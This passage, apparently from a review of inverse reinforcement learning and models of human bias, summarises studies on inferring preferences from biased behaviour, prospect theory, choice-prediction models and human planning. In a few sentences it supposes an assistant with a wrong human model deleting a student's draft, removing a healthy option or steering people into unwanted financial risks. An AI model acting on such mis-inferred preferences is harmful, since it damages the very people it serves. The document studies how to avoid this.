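Someone crossing a city usually chooses between walking, a taxi and the bus, without considering every possible sequence of steps. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people who choose between such routines as well as single actions, and uses the Boltzmann formula for both.

They illustrate the problem with a taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver knows the way to their own workplace, which is next to a common destination, so they drive to work first and then go one square west. An IRL algorithm that ignores routines has to explain the detour by assuming that the driver enjoys some of the streets on the way. In the simulation, this algorithm assigned the true reward function a lower probability as it observed more trips. In a further test, the researchers gave their own algorithm a list of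 plausible routines without saying which ones the driver used. After five trips, it assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard algorithm.

Cundy and Filan also used records of real people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. The algorithm saw the first few clicks and had to pick the player's target from two articles, so guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines such as "go to the article on Europe" raised the accuracy from 62% to 66%. The gain was much smaller than in the taxi example, and a method that used hand-designed features of the articles was more accurate.

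The best version of the model had about 150 routines, but a simple rule chose the articles that players visited most often, so the model did not need 150 new adjustable numbers. The main difficulty was the amount of computation. An observer can't see where one routine ends and another begins, and the number of ways to divide up a record grows exponentially with its length. Cundy and Filan therefore left out games of more than 20 steps.

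### Two systems that want different things

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models temptation with two reward functions instead of unusual discounting. In the model, one belongs to system 1, which is fast and automatic, and the other to system 2, which is slow and deliberate. A person maximises their system 2 reward minus a cost of self-control, which is the system 1 reward they give up multiplied by a number ψ.

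Suppose a doughnut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. For a snack to eat now, the doughnut is worth −1 overall and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so the person takes the doughnut if ψ is more than 2. For a snack to eat tomorrow, suppose system 1 has a discount factor of 0.6 and system 2 has one of 0.99. The doughnut is then worth −0.99 overall and the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so the person orders the smoothie if ψ is less than 3.3. A person with ψ = 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order a smoothie for tomorrow.

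Peysakhovich simulated people with these rewards on a grid. Those who started close to the doughnut ate it, and the others walked around it to reach the smoothie. A standard IRL algorithm inferred that the people liked doughnuts, even when given plenty of data and the true discount factors. An algorithm with the correct two-system model inferred that doughnuts were rewarding only to system 1.

Results were mixed when the two-system model was slightly wrong. One version of the model calculates the cost of self-control as if the person will give in to system 1 from the next step onwards, and another accounts for the self-control they will actually use. Applying the first version to people who fit the second led to the wrong conclusion about their preferences, but the reverse mistake still put the preferences in the right order.

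The model also needs the normative assumption, which Peysakhovich states openly, that system 2's rewards are what the person truly wants. The opposite assumption can fit the same behaviour. In the version that takes future self-control into account, the person maximises V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the total discounted rewards of systems 1 and 2. Dividing by ψ gives V₁ + V₂/ψ, which describes a person who truly wants system 1's rewards and for whom resisting system 2 takes effort. The best policy is the same in both cases, but an assistant that accepted the second description would remove the smoothie.

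### How much a wrong human model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases using one method. An optimal planner can work out the value V(s) of each state by repeatedly applying the Bellman update,

V(s) ← max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the maximum is over actions a and the sum is over the states s′ that might follow. Each bias changes one part of this formula.

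| Part of the update | Changed version | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities P | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely | Optimism or pessimism |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Illusion of control |
| Reward r | Large rewards count for less, and losses can count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
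| Sum of present and future reward | Gives weight to the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Later rewards count for too little or not at all | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 randomly generated environments, with 64 candidate reward functions. They scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the true reward function. Before any observations, each candidate has a probability of 1/64, so the log loss is about 4.2. A system that becomes confident in a wrong answer can have a much higher loss.

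When the system assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, its inferences were often so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. Using the wrong human model affected the inferences far more than which bias the person had.

To see why, suppose a reward worth 1 is nearby, a reward worth 3 is six steps away, and the person looks only four steps ahead. The system has the correct value for the nearby reward but assigns equal probability to the distant one being worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. The person can't see the distant reward, so they take the nearby one.

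| Human model | Probability given to the true value, 3 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No inference | 25% | 1.4 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | About one in 700 million | 20.4 |
| Short-sighted, looks three steps ahead | 25% | 1.4 |
| Short-sighted, looks five steps ahead | 25% | 1.4 |

Under the Boltzmann model, the person's choice is strong evidence that the distant reward is not worth having. The short-sighted models correctly imply that the choice gives no information about that reward. The assumed horizon does not have to be exact, but a model in which the person looks seven steps ahead would lead to the same mistake as the Boltzmann model.

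Chan and colleagues found the same pattern. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong parameter gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For short-sightedness, even a related type of bias was good enough. A model with a low discount factor worked better than the Boltzmann model for people with a fixed horizon, as did a model with a fixed horizon for people with a low discount factor.

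This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin an inference. But Chan and colleagues allowed only 64 reward functions, which excluded the enormous rewards and penalties that cancel out in that proof. Their results also look worse than those of Hong and colleagues, who found that errors grew gradually, partly because log loss has no upper limit and severely penalises false confidence.

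### When a bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found some strength of the bias that made a person's rewards easier to infer than if the person were perfectly rational, provided the system knew the person's planner exactly and had enough data. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. An optimal planner often does the same thing for many reward functions, while a biased one may do something different for each.

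In one grid, for example, a dangerous hole lies between two rewards. In certain squares, the optimal policy is to move away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An overly optimistic person ignores the danger and heads straight for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. Boltzmann noise also helps reveal preferences, because how often a person makes each choice reflects how strong their preference is.

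The researchers repeated the test in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into the next lane, which has two slower cars in it. The system has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on maintaining speed.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Log loss | What this is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 1.383 | Hardly better than guessing among the four weights (1.386) |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | Identifying one weight exactly but not distinguishing the other three |
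| 3 steps | 0.690 | Narrowing the four weights down to two |

A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars however much they care about speed. Drivers who plan less far ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but go off the road to overtake if they care a lot. The worse planners' behaviour therefore reveals more about how much they care about speed.

That information matters only if the system will face new situations, since otherwise it could copy an optimal driver. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases the system must know the exact rewards to make good decisions after the environment changes, but can learn nothing about them from optimal behaviour.

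This finding is limited because the comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder. A system also has to know the bias precisely to benefit from it, and nobody has such a precise model of a real person. The researchers suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which would at least make the bias known.

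### Learning the planner from data

A designer who hand-codes a bias into a model of human planning may choose the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late because they underestimated the work. A system that attributed the lateness to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. In the extreme case, it could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

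Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated Bellman updates. It takes a map and a reward function as input and produces a policy. They could train the network to reproduce a person's behaviour, or keep it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network cannot learn both without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which they call a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Each of their two algorithms adds another assumption:

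- The known-rewards algorithm assumes that the system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The near-optimal algorithm assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

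The researchers tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid with seven rewards. Six chose the best action according to their own planner, which was optimal in one case and biased in the other five. The other six used the same planners with Boltzmann noise added. Each score below is the share of the maximum reward a system would obtain by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred, averaged over each group.

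| Human model | People without noise | People with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Near-optimal algorithm without its optimal starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

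Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But for people without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of those six people were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a biased person often still ends up at the best location. A system that identifies the best location can go there and stay, so it scores well even if it gets everything else wrong.

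The near-optimal algorithm fails almost completely without its optimal starting point, as one would expect from the sign-reversed pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. The starting point supplies the normative assumption that people mostly pursue what they want.

The researchers concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the inaccuracy of the network. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98%, compared with 87% for the known-rewards algorithm and about 89% for the near-optimal one. The exact planner also did better for every biased person without noise. The learned planners usually did better for people with noise, and they did better over all 12 simulated people. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have beaten both, but the paper does not include one. The experiment is stronger evidence that the network was a poor planner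 in 2019 than that learning biases brings little benefit.

Learning also required far more data than anyone could collect for a single real person. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, and the known-rewards algorithm was given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) proposed a compromise in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. The usual Boltzmann model treats errors as independent, so someone with a 10% chance of making a mistake has a 0.1% chance of making it three times in a row. Real errors tend to persist, because someone who misunderstands a task misunderstands it every time. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions. In their model, a person is likely to have a good policy but may have a flawed one, and someone who has made a mistake once is much more likely to make it again. The system can therefore adapt to a person's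 errors during a single task without a list of named biases. They report that this predicted human behaviour about as well as imitation learning, with far less human data.

Researchers have also tested models of human behaviour in larger environments. In an assistance game, a person and a computer assistant share a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has to infer it while helping. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building tasks in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards as it plans. In a study with real people, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

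### The limits of simulated people

In most of these tests, the researchers know the true rewards because they wrote them. Chan and colleagues explain that inferences about real people are harder to check, because the experimenter can learn what a person wants only by asking or watching them, and both methods depend on assumptions about the person's biases. If the experimenter and the system shared a false assumption, they would agree and both be wrong.

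Experiments with real people usually avoid this problem by assigning the goal, such as a target article in Wikispeedia. This fairly tests whether a system can infer a goal that a person has accepted, but it doesn't cover preferences that nobody assigned, such as how much a person values free time. Evans and colleagues instead used other people's judgements as the standard, and named finding an alternative as a priority for future work.

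Simulations also make the problem easier by giving each simulated person a single bias, sometimes with noise. Real people have a mixture of biases, and psychologists have probably not discovered all of them. Chan and colleagues showed that assuming the right type of bias can be enough to infer preferences, but in their simulations the right type was always among the candidates.

### Helping without inferring a reward

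An assistant can sometimes help without knowing what a person ultimately wants. Reddy and colleagues built one for Lunar Lander that infers only where the player is trying to go next. It uses the player's beliefs about the controls to infer what they expect their action to do, then takes the action whose real effect is closest to that. In the boat example, a person who taps once expects to move two metres, so the assistant would tap twice.

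This avoids most of the problems with identifying rewards, although the system still needs some tasks with known goals to learn the person's beliefs. However, it corrects only one kind of mistake. If the person has a bad plan, the assistant helps them carry it out. It would take the naive diner along the short route and into the doughnut shop. Because it works only from the next step, it can't plan ahead for the person or carry on when they stop giving instructions.

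A reader of Christiano's essay suggested another approach, which is to preserve or increase the person's freedom to act. This needs no reward function either, but it assumes that extra options do no harm, and they can harm the sophisticated diner. If the branch on the short route were closed, the diner would take that route to the café, which is worth 2.0 to them at the start. When the branch is open, they take the longer route, which is worth only 1.6. An assistant that tried to maximise the diner's options would keep the branch open.

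## Experiments on human choice: how much structure prediction needs

A simulated person has only the biases a programmer gave them, so researchers have recorded many choices by real people and compared how well simple and complex models predict them, to find out how complex a model of people has to be. Many of these experiments use gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and people's choices between gambles depart from rational choice theory in well-known ways.

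### Prospect theory

The simplest model of a gambler multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results to get the gamble's expected value. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with a utility, so that a second £100 can matter less than the first. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, also replaces each probability with a decision weight.

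Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, tested a version with four parameters. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, the model predicts that people will value it at

w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂),

where v(z) is zᵅ for gains and −(−z)ᵝ for losses, and

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

The parameters α and β set the curvature of the value function for money, γ sets how strongly people distort probabilities, and δ raises or lowers all the probability weights. Many versions add a parameter for loss aversion, which makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, but researchers cannot estimate it from lotteries that contain only gains or only losses.

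The best-fitting values were α = 1.024, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. They give the following predictions for a lottery that pays either 100 francs or nothing.

| Chance of winning 100 francs | Decision weight | Predicted price | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 11 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 37 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 68 | 90 |

People with these parameters overpay for long shots and undervalue near-certain wins. Expected utility theory can't easily explain this combination, because a utility curve that lowers the price of the 90% lottery also lowers the price of the 5% one. Since α is close to 1, value is almost linear in money here, and nearly all of the effect comes from the weights.

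### Completeness

No rule that looks only at the lottery can predict every price, because different people price the same lottery differently. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure a theory's completeness, the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The researchers used data from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicts each lottery's expected value. To approximate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts the average price other people gave for each lottery.

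| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.8 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.7 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.4 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.6 | 100% |

With four parameters, prospect theory therefore predicts almost as well as a lookup table with 50 entries. The table still leaves 63% of the naive error, because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Prospect theory is a nearly complete model of the average student, but this is less useful to a system that has to learn what one student wants.

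Theories of false beliefs can be much less complete. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to write strings of eight coin flips that looked random, then tested how well two theories predicted the last flip from the first seven. The better theory was only 24% complete. Kőszegi and Rabin proposed to infer the same kinds of beliefs about coins from bets.

### How much a theory rules out

A theory could also score well by being flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility by fitting theories to sets of randomly generated lottery prices. The prices obey only a few basic rules, such as that a better lottery never gets a lower price. For each set, they divide the theory's smallest possible error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. A theory that fits every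 set perfectly scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive rule scores 1.

They tested four versions of prospect theory on the 25 Zurich lotteries that involve gains.

| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |
| Value of money and one weighting parameter | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two weighting parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
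| All three | 95% | 0.29 |

The three-parameter version removes 95% of the avoidable error in real people's data, but also 71% in invented data, so part of its success comes from flexibility. The 71% figure depends on how the researchers invent the data. Small changes to the random prices moved restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41, and on lotteries with three outcomes it was 0.50.

Adding a parameter for the value of money to the two weighting parameters raises completeness by only four percentage points and makes the theory much less restrictive. A researcher who only wants to predict these prices could reasonably leave it out. This is awkward for preference inference, because the value of money is the part of the model most like a reward function.

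Both measures use parameters fitted to the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead drew the parameters from a distribution based on earlier studies. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85% of its much smaller score. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike outcomes that fall short of their expectations, kept 3%. Einsiedler also found that the theories' formulas rule out little conceivable behaviour, while the parameter values from earlier studies rule out most of what remains.

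Much of prospect theory's content is therefore in its parameter values. A designer has to supply these before observing a new person, but can estimate them from other people's behaviour, which makes them easier to obtain than normative assumptions.

### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal flexibility

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares models by how short a description of the data each one allows. The length includes a penalty that grows with the range of data the model could have fitted. This practical measure is related to the description length in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it measures the length of the data under a model rather than the length of the model's program.

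The penalty can differ greatly between models with the same number of parameters. Cueva simulated people who priced 50 lotteries using either a two-parameter version of expected utility or a two-parameter model with only probability weighting. The penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the weighting model. These are natural logarithms, so the weighting model can fit about 25 times as wide a range of data. When expected utility was true, two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters picked the right model 48% of the time, while the description-length criterion did so 99% of the time.

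Cueva then chose a model separately for each of the 179 Zurich students. The description-length criterion selected a single weighting parameter for 86 students, two for 56, and the full four-parameter prospect theory for only 15. Cross-validation, which chooses the model that best predicts answers not used to fit it, selected the four-parameter version for 78. So the number of parameters a person seems to need depends on the criterion, even with the same 50 answers from each person.

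Another comparison supports the Boltzmann formula's treatment of errors. In an experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020), 96 people played a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Each person chose one of eight strategies, and Cueva compared five theories of how much people care about the other player's payoff. When the theories treated all departures from their predictions alike, none described the data more briefly than the assumption that all eight strategies were equally likely. When they used the Boltzmann formula, which makes errors rarer the more utility they lose, two of the five did. The better of these, in which people give some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as they do, shortened the description by about 11%.

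### The choice prediction competitions

Researchers have also tested models in open competitions, where nobody can adjust a model to the answers. Models in the 2015 competition had to reproduce 14 classic biases and predict repeated choices between two gambles, including some with unknown probabilities. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016) report in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* that a standard learning algorithm outperformed the other learning-based entries once they gave it features from psychological theories.

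*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems and kept another 60 for the test. They also published a baseline model, BEAST, which had done well in 2015. BEAST assumes that people respond to expected values but also imagine possible outcomes in several biased ways, partly to avoid regret.

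Plonsky and colleagues score a model by how many people's choices must be averaged to predict the next person's choice better than the model does.

| Entry | Rank among 20 | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with psychological features and BEAST's predictions | 1 | 23.7 |
| Behavioural model without machine learning | 2 | 22.7 |
| Machine learning without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

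The gap between the top two was not statistically significant. The winner used 38 features, but its predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so most of what it added to BEAST made only small corrections.

BEAST also did better than prospect theory on gambles with known probabilities and no feedback, where prospect theory should have been strongest. BEAST scored 15.2, and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. Prospect theory's 95% completeness on the Zurich lotteries therefore does not carry over to every kind of gamble, a possibility Fudenberg and colleagues had warned about.

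Psychological theory made up for the shortage of data when models had only 210 problems to learn from. Researchers still use theory this way. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes models trained first on 20,000 artificial choices generated by BEAST, then on a much smaller set of human choices.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

Four of the five members of the winning team then took part in a much larger experiment. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices for 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier data set. They trained neural networks under progressively weaker restrictions, so that each network could find the best theory of its type:

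- In the expected utility class, the network could learn any utility curve.
- In the prospect theory class, it could also learn any curve for weighting probabilities.
- In the value-based class, it could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as each gamble's value did not depend on the alternative.
- In the context-dependent class, it received both gambles and could produce any choice probability.

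All the classes except the context-dependent one use the Boltzmann formula and differ only in how they calculate a gamble's value. The best utility curve predicted the majority choice in 81.4% of problems. Adding a weighting curve raised this to 82.3%, and the context-dependent network, which is unrestricted, reached 84.8%, only 3.4 percentage points above expected utility. The classes differ more clearly in squared error, which also counts how far off each predicted probability is. The largest improvement came from letting one gamble affect the value of the other.

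Peterson and colleagues looked for the source of this improvement. Letting a payoff's utility depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only slightly, while letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped much more. Prospect theory predicted choices especially badly when one gamble was better in every outcome, and when people chose between a likely loss and a very uncertain alternative.

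The Boltzmann formula can predict choices badly when one option is better in every outcome. Suppose someone can have either £11 or £10 for certain. With β = 0.1, which might be about right for difficult gambles, the formula predicts that they will take the £11 only 52% of the time, but a real person sees at once that £11 is better. The formula fails because it depends only on the difference in value and not on how easy the comparison is.

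The researchers used these findings to build a simpler model with two utility curves and two weighting curves. Small neural networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are mixed. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model uses a fixed choice probability. The model matched the majority choice in 84.2% of problems and needed less data than the unrestricted network. When the researchers fitted it to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, slightly lower than the 0.063 for prospect theory.

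The complexity of the best model depends on how much data there is. Theories written by people tended to beat the networks on data sets the size of earlier ones, but the networks tended to do better with more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple. But none of the 21 other well-known theories they tested did better than prospect theory, so adding detail by hand might not have helped.

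### Games against other people

In a game, the best choice also depends on what someone else will do. Economists traditionally predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each player makes the best response to the other's strategy. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tested this prediction on 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. Each game had two players with two options each, and participants received no feedback between games. The researchers used a neural network instead of a lookup table to set the upper limit for completeness.

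| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Noisy, risk-averse response to an opponent who plays at random | 82% |
| Noisy response to an opponent who also reasons, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| The same, but the depth of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

A simple model again captures most of the predictable variation. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang had found something similar in 466 larger games. They compared two one-parameter models, one in which people respond noisily, as if their opponent played at random, and one in which people reason to different depths. The first fitted real play better and also ruled out more hypothetical patterns of play.

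Most of the remaining improvement in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came from allowing people's reliability to vary between games. Ignoring this variation can distort inferred preferences. Suppose someone takes the better of two options 88% of the time in an easy game and 60% of the time in a hard one, and the real difference in value is 1 in both. A system that assumes β = 2 throughout will infer a difference of 1 in the easy game but only 0.2 in the hard one, because it attributes the effect of difficulty to a weaker preference. With β = 0.4 for the hard game, it would infer the correct difference in both.

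Zhu and colleagues used their results to build an index of how difficult a game is, which takes into account how many steps of reasoning the game requires, how hard the trade-offs are, and how much the payoffs vary. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over games that scored higher (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their answers (0.24). These correlations are modest. A system that infers preferences could not calculate the index directly, because the index depends on the payoffs it is meant to infer, but the system could still measure how long people take.

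Some of the context-dependence that Peterson and colleagues found may also come from changes in reliability, because a lower β and smaller utilities have the same effect in the Boltzmann formula. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the two utility curves in their mixture have different shapes: one weights gains and losses equally, and the other gives losses more weight.

### Centaur and very small networks

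Gambles and games are a small part of human behaviour. *Centaur* (2024) presents a single model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Binz and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a data set of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur outperformed existing cognitive models at predicting the choices of people whose data it was not trained on. It also generalised to new cover stories, altered tasks and entirely new domains. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that Centaur matched human behaviour more closely than the original Llama model, so the further training made a difference.

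At two bytes per parameter, Centaur takes up about 140 gigabytes. Binz and colleagues kept Llama's original parameters fixed and used ten million choices to train a much smaller set of additional ones. Most of what Centaur contains therefore comes from the text Llama was trained on, which includes a great deal of writing by and about people.

This makes its success harder to interpret. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, accepts that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, but questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model works as the mind does. It also argues that evaluators need to examine such a model's training data carefully. That seems right, because a language model trained on descriptions of an experiment, or of many similar ones, may predict the usual result without representing whatever process produced it. This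 might not matter for prediction, but a system that infers preferences has to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has written about.

At the other extreme, *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses recurrent networks with only a few units to carry numbers forward from one choice to the next. A few units may be enough for simple reward-learning tasks, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and sees the reward for each choice. A standard learning rule keeps one estimate per option and moves it part of the way towards each new reward. If the estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.6. A network with one or two units can store estimates like these, and researchers can plot how each reward changes them to identify the strategy.

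Centaur and the tiny networks are compatible because they cover very different ranges of behaviour. Later work suggests that Centaur may be much larger than any single task requires. Researchers have repeatedly refined an interpretable model of one task until it predicted behaviour almost as well as Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reviews this research and describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as short computer programs. These programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-written models. A short program can therefore describe a person's behaviour in one experiment, but describing their behaviour as a whole could still take a very long collection of programs if every new task needed its own.

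Centaur is also the closest thing yet to the lookup table of human behaviour that Christiano imagined, at least for psychology experiments, and like that table it does not show which choices are mistakes.

### The same predictions, different preferences

All of these studies score models by how well they predict choices, but a model can predict well and still be wrong about why people choose. Cueva simulated people who were cautious about gambles only because extra money was worth less and less to them. When the payoffs in the experiment covered a narrow range, cross-validation picked the correct model only 56% of the time. In the other cases, it picked a model in which people value money in proportion to its amount but distort probabilities. A financial adviser who believed that model might push these people towards risks they have good reason to avoid.

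A better experiment can solve this problem. When the payoffs and probabilities both varied widely, cross-validation was right 97% of the time. But some questions remain even when the model and its parameters are exactly right. Suppose a ticket with a 5% chance of winning 100 francs costs 8 francs. Prospect theory with the Zurich parameters values the ticket at 11 francs, so it predicts that people will buy it. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

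- They handle small probabilities badly, and a helpful assistant would talk them out of buying.
- They enjoy having something to hope for, and the assistant should buy the ticket.
- They don't entirely believe the stated odds, and the assistant should check them.

Plonsky and colleagues take the last possibility seriously and argue that researchers should reconsider the usual assumption that participants understand and believe the odds they are told. The decision weight is the same in all three cases, so every predicted price is the same too.

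The mixture model raises a similar question about losses. Consider an even chance of winning £100 or losing £60. If the utility curve treats gains and losses alike, the gamble is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the person should take it. If losses count double, it is worth 50 − 60 = −10. Peterson and colleagues' model can use either curve, depending on what else is on offer, which helps it predict people's choices. An assistant that has to accept or refuse the gamble on someone's behalf must decide which curve represents what the person wants, and the model does not contain that information. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that turning their description of how people choose into an account of how people should choose would take further human work.

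## Experiments on how people plan

A gamble takes a single decision, and everything that matters about it is on the screen. Getting most things people want takes several steps, so people have to work out where each step would lead. With two options at every step, there are 8 possible sequences of three moves and 256 sequences of eight, and people rarely consider them all. A realistic model of planning therefore has to specify which possibilities a person considers. Psychologists have studied this with puzzles and games, where the researchers know what the players are trying to achieve.

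### Giving up on a path after a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 people to move between six locations by pressing one of two buttons at each. Each move won or lost a fixed sum. The largest gain was 140 pence, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. After learning the map and the sums, participants had to plan two to eight moves to earn as much as possible in total.

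A model that searches every sequence to its end predicted 77% of people's choices. The best model predicted 91%, using five adjustable numbers for each person. It values a move at

r + (1 − g) × (value of the best next move),

where r is the immediate gain or loss and g is the probability that the person stops thinking ahead at that point. The model has one value of g for large losses and another for all other moves. A third number sets how strongly money affects choices. The other two describe a learned attraction to locations that have paid well in the past, and this attraction could cost people money. At one location, a move that lost 20 pence often led on to the largest prize. When people had only one move left and could not reach the prize, they still chose to lose 20 pence rather than win 20 about 40% of the time.

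When someone stops thinking ahead after a large loss, Huys and colleagues call it "pruning", because it cuts a branch off the tree of possible moves. Suppose someone stops 60% of the time after a large loss and 20% of the time after any other move. A path that loses 100 and then wins 140 is worth −100 + 0.4 × 140 = −44 to them. A path that loses 20 and then wins 20 is worth −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. They take the second path and earn nothing, although the first would have earned them 40.

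An observer who assumed that this person looks all the way ahead would probably conclude that they hate large losses. In the extreme case, a person who always stops planning at a large loss would value the first path at −100, ignoring the later prize of 140. A person who looks ahead would give it the same value if losing 100 felt like losing 240. Changing the prize would distinguish the two explanations. If it falls from 140 to 20, the path becomes 120 worse for the person who hates losses, but no worse for the person who never looks past the loss.

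The map contained enough variety for Huys and colleagues to estimate both pruning and loss aversion. When they let the value of each gain and loss vary freely, they still found pruning, and people gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains. However, once the model included the learned attraction, adding loss aversion no longer improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

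People also pruned when doing so ruled out the best path. In the group with losses of 140, at least one of the best paths always avoided the large loss, so pruning did no harm. In the other two groups, the best path often went through the loss, but people pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that people do not adjust to the task.

### Looking further ahead with practice

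Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a much larger problem, a game with about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

Their model quickly scores each position by counting certain patterns of pieces, then explores the most promising moves and drops those that score badly. It also skips some patterns at random, as a distracted player would. Four parameters set the size of the search, the threshold for dropping a move, the rate of oversights and the noise level. The model also needs weights for the patterns, so it has more parameters than the pruning model.

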